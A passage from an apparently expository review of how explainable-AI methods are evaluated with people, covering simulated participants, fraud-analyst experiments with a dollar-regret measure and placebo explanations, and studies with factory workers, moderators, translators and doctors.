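Three of the studies had only three conditions, which makes a high correlation easy to get by chance. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order matches exactly one time in six and gives a correlation of 0.5 or better half the time. Across these three studies, the 14 models produced 18 exact matches in 42 attempts, compared with seven expected from random orders. The models did better than chance, but their 18 matches are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be, because the models saw the same materials and several came from the same company. An interval can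 also be above zero when a model gets the order wrong. GPT-4o's correlation for reliance was exactly 0.50 in nearly every resample, so it consistently put one pair of conditions in the wrong order.

The language models' results agreed least with people's when the task was to improve a model. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals adjusted a diabetes model's training data, and they did best when shown information about both the data and the model. Each language model had five attempts at a similar task. Kenny and colleagues examined 420 of the fourth attempts and found that only 40 set a new best accuracy, about half of those by getting just one more case right out of 116. About a fifth of the responses got the given numbers or rules wrong. The differences between conditions in the human study were also small, so even small errors could hide them.

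The other results have weaknesses too. In the reliance study's second task, people guessed someone's profession from a biography. The language models did so well at this without help that explanations could improve their performance very little, and Kenny and colleagues moved the task to an appendix. In the remaining task, on income, the comparison arm had no AI advice, so a gain over it could come from the advice rather than the explanation. In the loan study, no person rated the plans that the models rated. The correlation of 0.51 shows that the models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, as people had been in a different loan study.

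The human rankings are also uncertain, although the analysis treats them as fixed. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. A second group of people might produce a different order, so a language model that disagrees with the first group's order isn't necessarily wrong.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement studies with people, for instance to choose which explanations to test. They estimate that about 100 responses per condition are enough for most models to rank the conditions consistently, though the ranking may still be wrong. Across 26 comparisons between conditions, the models agreed with people more often when the human results differed more (a correlation of 0.54).

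Simulated participants are therefore most reliable for large differences, which a small study with people can also detect. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one attribution method on 30 online participants at about $50 per task. Detecting small differences takes hundreds of participants, so simulation would save the most money on the comparisons where its rankings are least reliable.

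## How is a study with real experts on a real task built?

Martin and colleagues tried to simulate professionals who review online purchases for fraud. Two earlier studies tested explanations on the same kind of work, both with the same three analysts at a large retailer. *How can I choose an explainer?*, by Jesus, Bento and colleagues, appeared in 2021. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, first appeared in 2022. The second team included several members of the first and set out to remove simplifications from the original design. They reached different conclusions, which shows how far the design of an application-grounded study can affect its result.

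### Three stages of information

The retailer's model gives every purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the purchases in between, where the model is least certain. They can see each purchase's addresses, items and device, and the history of the card or account.

Jesus and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. They used, in successive stages, the three conditions that Ma and colleagues compared on credit applicants. Analysts first saw only the data about each purchase, then the data and the model's score, and finally both of these with an explanation from one of the three methods. Because the stages always came in this order, practice and fatigue could also contribute to any difference between them.

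All three methods used the same display, so that analysts would respond to an explanation's content rather than its appearance. The display listed the six features with the largest influence, described in plain words, with red for features that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. After reviewing each purchase that came with an explanation, analysts rated whether the explanation had covered the relevant information, sped up their decision and been useful.

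The researchers drew 1,300 past purchases with known outcomes from the review band, aiming for half to be fraudulent. They used 200 in each of the first two stages. From those results, they calculated that 300 purchases per explanation method would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points.

The researchers needed different statistical tests for accuracy and decision time. A decision is either right or wrong, so they used a chi-squared test to compare the counts of right and wrong decisions. A few very slow decisions can distort an average time, so the researchers compared times using rank-based tests (Kruskal–Wallis for several arms at once, Mann–Whitney for two).

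Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the arms did not differ. With many comparisons, some will have low p-values by chance, so Jesus and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Three p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20 become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. The researchers accepted anything below 0.10 as significant, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

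### Results of the 2021 study

| What analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
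| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Seeing the model's score made them about 15 seconds faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08), to little better than chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest the score was unhelpful because every purchase under review was close to the model's decision threshold. Explanations recovered 5 to 9 of the lost points. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 9.

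The 11-point drop in accuracy is also uncertain because the two arms had different shares of fraud. The reported percentages imply that 92 of the 200 data-only purchases were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the score arm. Analysts approved most purchases whatever they saw, which raised their accuracy in the arm with less fraud. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases are weighted equally in both arms, accuracy falls from 60.1% to 52.7%. A drop of 7 points would probably not have passed the researchers' own test.

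Analysts gave LIME the worst ratings for speeding up their decisions. Jesus and colleagues suggest this was probably because its explanations hardly varied. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, so analysts would learn little from seeing it again. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45.3% of its explanations.

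### What the second study changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected that the analysts in the 2021 study were not quite doing their normal job. Fraud makes up much less than 50% of the real review queue, and analysts there can also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, who may investigate further or call the customer. Accuracy also gives a missed fraud the same weight as a blocked legitimate customer, and a $10 purchase the same weight as a $1,000 one.

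The new study kept the actual fraud rate of about 15%, added the option to escalate, and used 500 purchases in every arm. Participants answered the same questions after decisions in all arms, including those without explanations, and the study ended with interviews. It also added two placebo arms, whose "explanations" listed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the IP address.

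The study had only three analysts, too few to split among its seven arms, so each analyst worked in every arm and the researchers randomly assigned purchases to arms.

### Percent dollar regret

To replace accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues defined percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. They begin with what each decision is worth to the retailer, as a multiple of the purchase price *v*:

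| Decision | Worth to the retailer |
|---|---|
| Approve a legitimate purchase | (1 + λ)v |
| Decline a legitimate purchase | [(1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ]v |
| Decline a fraudulent purchase | 0 |
| Approve a fraudulent purchase | a loss of αv |

Here λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of the purchase value, β is the chance that a declined customer abandons the purchase, and δ is the chance that the customer never returns. The researchers chose λ = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 after analysing data and consulting the analysts. With λ = 3, an approved legitimate purchase of $100 is worth $400 to the retailer, $100 from the sale and $300 from expected future business.

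Declining that purchase costs the difference between the first two rows of the table:

(1 + λ) − [(1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ] = β + δλ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8

The retailer loses $80 on average, because many declined customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, since α is 3. The retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Regret adds up these losses and divides them by the most the retailer could have earned:

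regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

Suppose an analyst reviews 17 legitimate and 3 fraudulent payments of $100 each. The most the retailer can earn is 17 × $400 = $6,800.

| What the analyst does | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one fraud | 95% | $300 | 4.4% |
| Declines three legitimate payments | 85% | $240 | 3.5% |
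| Approves all 20 payments | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

The analyst who misses one fraud is more accurate than the one who declines three honest customers, but costs the retailer more. The other two analysts have the same accuracy, but one loses almost four times as much money as the other.

The paper prints α as −3, which does not work in its formula. The formula adds α to the losses, so a negative value would reward the retailer for every missed fraud, and the first analyst in the example would have a regret of −4.4%. The value −3 makes sense as revenue, because a missed fraud reduces what the retailer earns. But the formula subtracts earned revenue from possible revenue, which should turn −3 into +3, and the paper seems to have omitted this change of sign. The study's results fit +3. The paper reports a regret of 8.9% for the score arm. If all purchases had the same value, that arm's error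 rates would give 9.1% with +3 and −4.3% with −3.

Regret also needs to be read together with decision time. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that a senior analyst always makes the right decision, so an analyst who escalated every purchase would have zero regret. To account for the extra work, they add 600 seconds to the decision time of each escalated purchase.

### Results of the second study

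The last column of the table removes the 600-second penalty from the average, which leaves roughly the time analysts spent on a purchase themselves.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Escalated | Time | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
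| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 48.8 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

This time the score helped, cutting the average decision from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds and raising accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03). About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from a 3.7-point drop in the escalation rate, at 600 seconds per escalation. Analysts' own time on a purchase fell by only about 6 seconds.

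However, the score did not measurably reduce regret. Accuracy rose because analysts wrongly declined fewer legitimate purchases, but the researchers gave those mistakes little weight. Analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score.

None of the three explanation methods detectably improved regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. But analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and at least 10 percentage points more when explanations were added. If the researchers had relied on the analysts' opinions, as many studies do, they would have concluded that the explanations worked.

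Accuracy is a poor guide at this fraud rate, because approving every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than any arm in the table. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, partly because analysts who saw it declined few legitimate purchases but let through 61% of the frauds. Error rates don't fully explain its regret. Analysts who saw random features missed the same share of frauds and declined more legitimate purchases, yet their regret was only 9.0%. The frauds missed in the LIME arm must have been worth more on average, and with about 46 missed, a few expensive ones could explain the difference.

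The results also don't establish that the explanations were harmless. The share of frauds that analysts caught was about 10 percentage points lower with any of the three explanation methods than with the score alone. But at a fraud rate of 15%, 500 purchases contain only about 75 frauds, so a difference this large between two arms could easily be chance.

### What placebo explanations can show

An explanation might change decisions regardless of its content, because it gives analysts more to read, makes the system look more sophisticated, or prompts them to look at a purchase again. If real explanations and random features had reduced regret equally, the content of the explanations could not have been the reason. Nguyen and colleagues had used the same logic with lay participants when they included a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier.

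In the fraud study, real explanations produced no gain, but the placebos help to explain why real explanations slowed analysts. Irrelevant features slowed analysts by about 11 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.08), so at least some of the delay from real explanations probably came from having more to read. Without the escalation penalty, analysts spent longer on purchases with either placebo than with any real explanation.

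A placebo works best when people can't recognise it, and these analysts could recognise theirs. They rated their information as much worse in both placebo arms, even compared with the arm that showed only the data, although the placebo arms contained the same data plus the score. They were also less confident with the placebos than with real explanations. A team could make a more convincing placebo by showing the real explanation of a different purchase, which would list plausible features in the usual format. The placebo arms also came last, when analysts had had the most practice at ignoring unhelpful information.

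### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study found reliable evidence that explanations improved decisions beyond what the score achieved. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues. They write that the earlier study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in one and raised it by almost 6 in the other.

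It is tempting to blame the unrealistic fraud rate. We can check part of this by taking the error rates from 2021 and calculating what accuracy would have been if 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent:

| What analysts saw in 2021 | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% |
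| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% |

The best-known result of the 2021 study, that analysts do best with the data alone, no longer holds. Analysts now do better with any of the three explanation methods than with the data alone, because those who saw explanations declined fewer legitimate purchases, and legitimate purchases now make up most of the sample. Analysts still do worst with the score alone, so the change in fraud rate can't by itself explain why the score helped in the second study.

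This calculation assumes that analysts would have made the same proportion of errors at either fraud rate, but people who find fraud in every second purchase may become more suspicious. The second study also changed the response options, the measure, the sample size and the questions. The analysts had experience from the first study and reviewed different purchases. With the data alone, they caught 49% of frauds, up from 36% in the first. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which change reversed the effect of the score, or whether chance played a part. Researchers would have to vary one feature at a time to find out, for instance by giving analysts the same kinds of purchases with and without the option to escalate.

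### Later studies outside medicine

More recent studies in other workplaces have had more participants, and some have found that explanations help. The largest effect comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They had workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect 200 images of circuit boards in at most 35 minutes. All workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score, and one group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The researchers invited everyone available on one shift and analysed results from 48 people, who averaged 13.8 years' experience.

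Unlike the fraud researchers, Senoner and colleagues could randomly assign each person to a single display, so practice with one display didn't affect work with another. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approves everything scores only 50%, no matter how rare defects are.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
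|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

The gain of 7.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it took no extra time. The figures on wrong predictions are less informative, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The study also had no arm without AI, so it can't show how well these workers would have done alone. Defects were more common than usual, at 14%.

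Heatmaps may have succeeded where the fraud explanations failed because a worker can check them. If a heatmap marks a missing component, the worker can look at that spot and see whether the component is there. If an attribution shows that the delivery address raised the fraud score, the analyst has nothing comparable to look at. The heatmap gives the worker new information, the location of a suspected defect, although Senoner and colleagues argue that it adds no information to the AI's prediction, since the score is the same in both arms. A plain arrow from a colleague might have helped just as much, so the result is better evidence for showing people where to look than for explaining how a model works. When the researchers repeated the task with lay participants recruited online, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so in this case a cheaper study would have given nearly the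 same answer.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that the form of an explanation mattered. Twenty-five professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, about 12 hours of work at their average speed. They saw 800 posts without explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words marked and labelled, for instance as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the blocks of posts, so that no condition always had the easier posts.

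Marked words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, with no measurable change in accuracy. The general policy rule saved no time, and 12% of moderators said they had ignored it completely. The moderators already knew the policy, so they gained more from seeing which words were at issue.

Calabrese and colleagues used explanations written by people because the best available model scored only about 53% on a standard measure of quality. With these, they simulated a model that explained 80% of the posts correctly. Another 10% of the posts broke no rule but were presented as violations, and the last 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The saving is therefore what moderators could gain from a much better model than existed at the time. The posts came from a public dataset, and 48% of the moderators said these posts differed from the ones they usually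 review.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested how much translators could gain from better explanations. They asked professionals to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, with highlights on words that were probably wrong. In two arms, the highlights came from automatic methods. In a best-case arm, the highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. If even these highlights didn't help, more accurate software would be unlikely to help either.

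Only 24 translators did the main task, three per arm for each language, and some translators work much faster than others. Sarti and colleagues therefore timed everyone on a practice task, divided them into fast, average and slow groups, and randomly assigned people from each group across the arms. After the main task, everyone edited more text without highlights, which gave a second measure of each person's speed. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, to test how carefully people checked.

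No kind of highlight, not even the best-case version, made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights were slower on biomedical texts than they later were without them, while two-thirds were faster on social-media posts. A company that tested only one kind of text could have reached either conclusion. Differences between translators were larger than differences between the arms, so with three people in each group the study could not have detected a modest benefit.

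### Four requirements

Amarasinghe and colleagues list four things that a study needs before it can show whether an explanation is useful in practice:

- **The real task**, including measures of performance that reflect the organisation's goals.
- **Real data** from the place where people will use the system.
- **Real users** who do the task professionally.
- **Sound inference**, which means enough cases, the right arms for comparison and a valid analysis.

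By this standard, the Snapchat study falls short on data, because its posts came from elsewhere. Sarti and colleagues simplified the task by leaving out the glossaries and spell-checkers that translators normally use. The Siemens study is strong on all four points, apart from its raised defect rate and its lack of an arm without AI. The second fraud study is strongest on task, data and users, but its three analysts said they normally learn from feedback on past decisions, which the experiment didn't give them. Three people are also too few to show how analysts elsewhere would respond.

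Real data do not always come with correct answers. The retailer knew which of its past purchases had turned out to be fraudulent, but Calabrese and colleagues had to compare professional moderators with labels from online workers, even though platforms normally treat the moderators' decisions as correct. For a study of security alerts, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had two senior analysts check the correct answers in advance. Participants then sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Half of the 24 participants were security analysts and half were graduate students, so an average over the whole group would only partly describe experts.

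The requirements also conflict. If each purchase in the second fraud study had one review, the 3,500 decisions took about 45 hours, or 15 hours per analyst. That is little time for a study of this kind, and it was not enough to detect moderate differences in the share of frauds they caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in that share, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the bank would need about 390 frauds in each arm, even if it could treat every decision as independent. At a fraud rate of 15%, that means 2,600 payments and about 33 hours of analysts' time per arm. If half of the payments were fraudulent, 780 payments and 10 hours per arm would be enough, but the analysts' queue would be very different from their normal one.

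## What have studies with doctors found?

Many evaluations in medicine involve working experts, but few test the real task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI output for medical images. It sorts the studies by how close each came to clinical practice.

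| What the clinicians did | Studies |
|---|---|
| One to three specialists checked whether explanations looked right | 8 |
| Answered a questionnaire about explanations | 13 |
| Diagnosed cases with and without explanations | 12 |
| Diagnosed cases and also gave interviews or thought aloud | 10 |
| Used the system with patients, or in conditions close to that | 4 |
| Other designs, such as eye-tracking or consensus meetings | 4 |

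The first five rows progress from opinions on explanations, through diagnosis from stored cases, to use with patients. None of the 51 studies took the next step of measuring whether patients' health improved.

### Opinions on explanations

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), is on the lowest rung. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed the records of ten COVID-19 patients from its emergency department. They saw predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed, with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network, which shows how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

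The clinicians liked SHAP best, mainly for its simplicity. Two clinicians rated the explanations for each patient, but no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. A hospital that asked only one or two of its doctors which method to use could easily get a different answer from others.

On average, the clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This may exaggerate the problem, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital's decision. The clinicians also saw all the correct predictions before any wrong ones, which may have built up their trust.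 Every clinician was given explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations made them more likely to accept the predictions.

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 20 of the 22 studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful reported a positive result. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, and the other two found mixed results or no effect.

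### Neurosurgeons with a heatmap

At the next level up, researchers give doctors past cases with known answers and count correct diagnoses. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastomas (grade IV brain tumours) from grade II or III tumours on 25 stored MRI scans. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, could change it after seeing the AI's prediction, and could change it again after seeing a heatmap. The AI alone classified 88.0% of the scans correctly.

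| | Alone | With AI prediction | With heatmap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Decisions where doctor and AI were both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Decisions where only the AI was right | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Decisions where only the doctor was right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Decisions where both were wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The prediction produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002), but the heatmap did not (p = 0.35). After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons changed 44 answers, always to agree with the AI. They corrected 36 of the 94 answers that they had wrong and the AI had right, and gave up 8 of the 50 that they had right and the AI had wrong.

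When the heatmap appeared, 105 of the neurosurgeons' 759 answers were still wrong. After seeing it, they corrected nine and changed four right answers to wrong ones. Jin and colleagues had chosen the heatmap method, SmoothGrad, because it was the most faithful of 16 candidates, so the best automatic score did not lead to measurably better decisions. They suggest that the heatmaps showed where the AI had found something important but did not describe any clinical feature, so doctors had no way to recognise a bad prediction.

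The study was better suited to testing whether the prediction helped doctors than whether the heatmap did. Jin and colleagues had estimated from a pilot that 13 participants would be enough to detect the large effect of the prediction, but detecting a heatmap effect of one or two points would take many more. They also excluded volunteers who scored 55% or less without the AI, to remove people who were guessing. But 18 of the 25 tumours were glioblastomas, so someone who answered "glioblastoma" every time would have scored 72% and stayed in the study. The rule may instead have removed less accurate doctors who stood to gain the most from help.

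### Dermatologists with named features

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also used stored cases, but with a more specific kind of explanation. Their system named the features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and outlined each feature on the image. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while seeing only the AI's prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images while seeing both the prediction and the explanation. The researchers didn't tell them that the images were the same.

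Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). With only 16 images, each one accounts for 6.25 points, so the 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. If each of the 54 who changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13. The evidence for an average gain is therefore reasonable but not strong.

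Most participants worked online, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. A separate group of 25 worked on site with more precise eye-tracking equipment, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. The two gains are similar in size, so the lack of significance on site mostly reflects the smaller group.

In the sessions with usable eye-tracking data, the dermatologists also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they had explanations, on 87.4% of images compared with 85.5% without them. The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the larger set the images came from, better than the dermatologists' average, so some of their gain could come from deferring to it more.

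An earlier study by the same group found a smaller, non-significant gain from explanations. Chanda and colleagues list several possible reasons. In the earlier study, participants also had to rate their confidence and trust, the AI was less accurate, and the display included explanations that the AI rated as uncertain. As in the two fraud studies, too many things changed at once to identify the cause.

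### Radiologists with three kinds of text

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. This study also used stored cases. Each radiologist read 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and one or two scans, and typed a diagnosis for each, giving 2,020 assessments in total.

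The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group had no AI, and each of the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

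| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, and the radiologists who saw it also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped them recognise the model's mistakes. The last column supports this only in part, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

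Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better answers. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one more correct answer can raise the score of a radiologist who accepts it by up to 5 points. The researchers checked this using only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the list group 95.8%, the diagnosis-only group 89.6% and the group without AI 77.6%, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this check leaves out cases where the AI made more difference. When they included all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. A cleaner test would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

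Radiologists who saw the list did badly in the seven cases where its first choice was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so a study that only asked for their opinions would have missed the differences. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so the radiologists who saw its answers would have done better on average by accepting all of them.

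### Why the results differ

Explanations barely helped the neurosurgeons and helped the dermatologists a little, and their effect on the radiologists depended on the format. The results probably differ partly because the doctors saw different kinds of explanation. A heatmap marks a region, whereas a named feature gives a doctor a claim to check against the image. Ud Din and colleagues compare three studies of prostate scans that fit this pattern. In one, radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, and in another, heatmaps did not help them find more tumours. In the third, the explanations used clinical concepts, and radiologists scored scans more accurately. Each study had only seven to ten radiologists.

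Adding other information to a heatmap may also help. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that, in a study with four readers, a heatmap alone did not improve diagnoses of suspicious breast findings, but adding the AI's level of certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%.

In a review of clinicians' evaluations, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts are more promising than heatmaps. However, the study they describe as the most rigorous is human-grounded. Its 118 participants, who had no medical expertise, preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap.

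The order of conditions can also create or hide a gain. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of that rise could come from seeing each image twice. In the study with neurosurgeons, a fixed order may have hidden a gain, because the neurosurgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw a heatmap and may have been reluctant to change it. Spitzer and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning each radiologist to one format, but their groups, of 23 to 30 people, may have differed in skill by chance.

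Researchers also choose cases that differ from those doctors normally see. Half of the dermatologists' images were melanomas, compared with about 22% of the biopsied lesions in the full dataset, and most lesions in a clinic are clearly harmless. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), each doctor's set of X-rays had a higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the wider group of patients. Extra cases of disease make a study more efficient, but they can make false alarms harder to detect. Suppose an explanation makes doctors suspect cancer in one more healthy person out of every 100. A test with eight healthy images would be too small to reveal this. In breast screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, it would add more false alarms than there are cancers.

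Finally, doctors who are already accurate have less to gain. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study in Singapore, found that AI assistance raised the accuracy of junior trainees from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior trainees from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants went from 82.3% to 83.9%, which was not a significant change. An explanation usually has even less room to help, because doctors see it with a prediction that has already corrected some mistakes. But limited room can't explain why the neurosurgeons' heatmaps failed, because 105 wrong answers remained. Chanda and colleagues also found no relation between a dermatologist's experience and the gain from explanations.

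### How good the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues rated 8 of the 51 studies they reviewed (15.7%) at low risk of bias, meaning that design flaws were unlikely to have distorted the results. They automatically rated a study as high risk if it had fewer than ten clinicians, and the median study had ten. One of the eight low-risk studies is the study with 118 non-experts.

They also report that 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions (68%) found a positive effect, but explanations did not necessarily cause the effect in all 23. They count the study of neurosurgeons as positive because of its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came before anyone saw a heatmap. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% without help to 90.6% with a language model's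 diagnosis and reasoning. It has no prediction-only arm, so its results can't show how much of the rise came from the reasoning.

### Use with patients

An AI's results on stored cases may not hold in a working clinic, even when the AI is evaluated on its own. In a test on 115,973 stored mammograms, Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first radiologist to read each case. When researchers ran the system at 12 live sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which it flagged a case, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

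The four studies that Ud Din and colleagues place closest to practice had mixed results. They report that 45 emergency physicians who received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses, while a system for grading narrowed neck arteries improved diagnosis at three centres. In a third study, 46 clinicians in six hospitals used explanations of fetal ultrasound scans. This setting was close to practice, but the main result is how useful the clinicians found the explanations, which is the weakest type of measure.

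Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, looked for studies that tested AI systems where patients receive care, such as emergency departments and mobile screening units. They found 20 studies, covering about 78,000 patients. Fifteen never mentioned explanations, and only two showed any to users. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them. This matters because in 13 of the studies the AI allowed non-specialists to do work that normally requires a specialist, and non-specialists are less able to spot a wrong prediction unaided.

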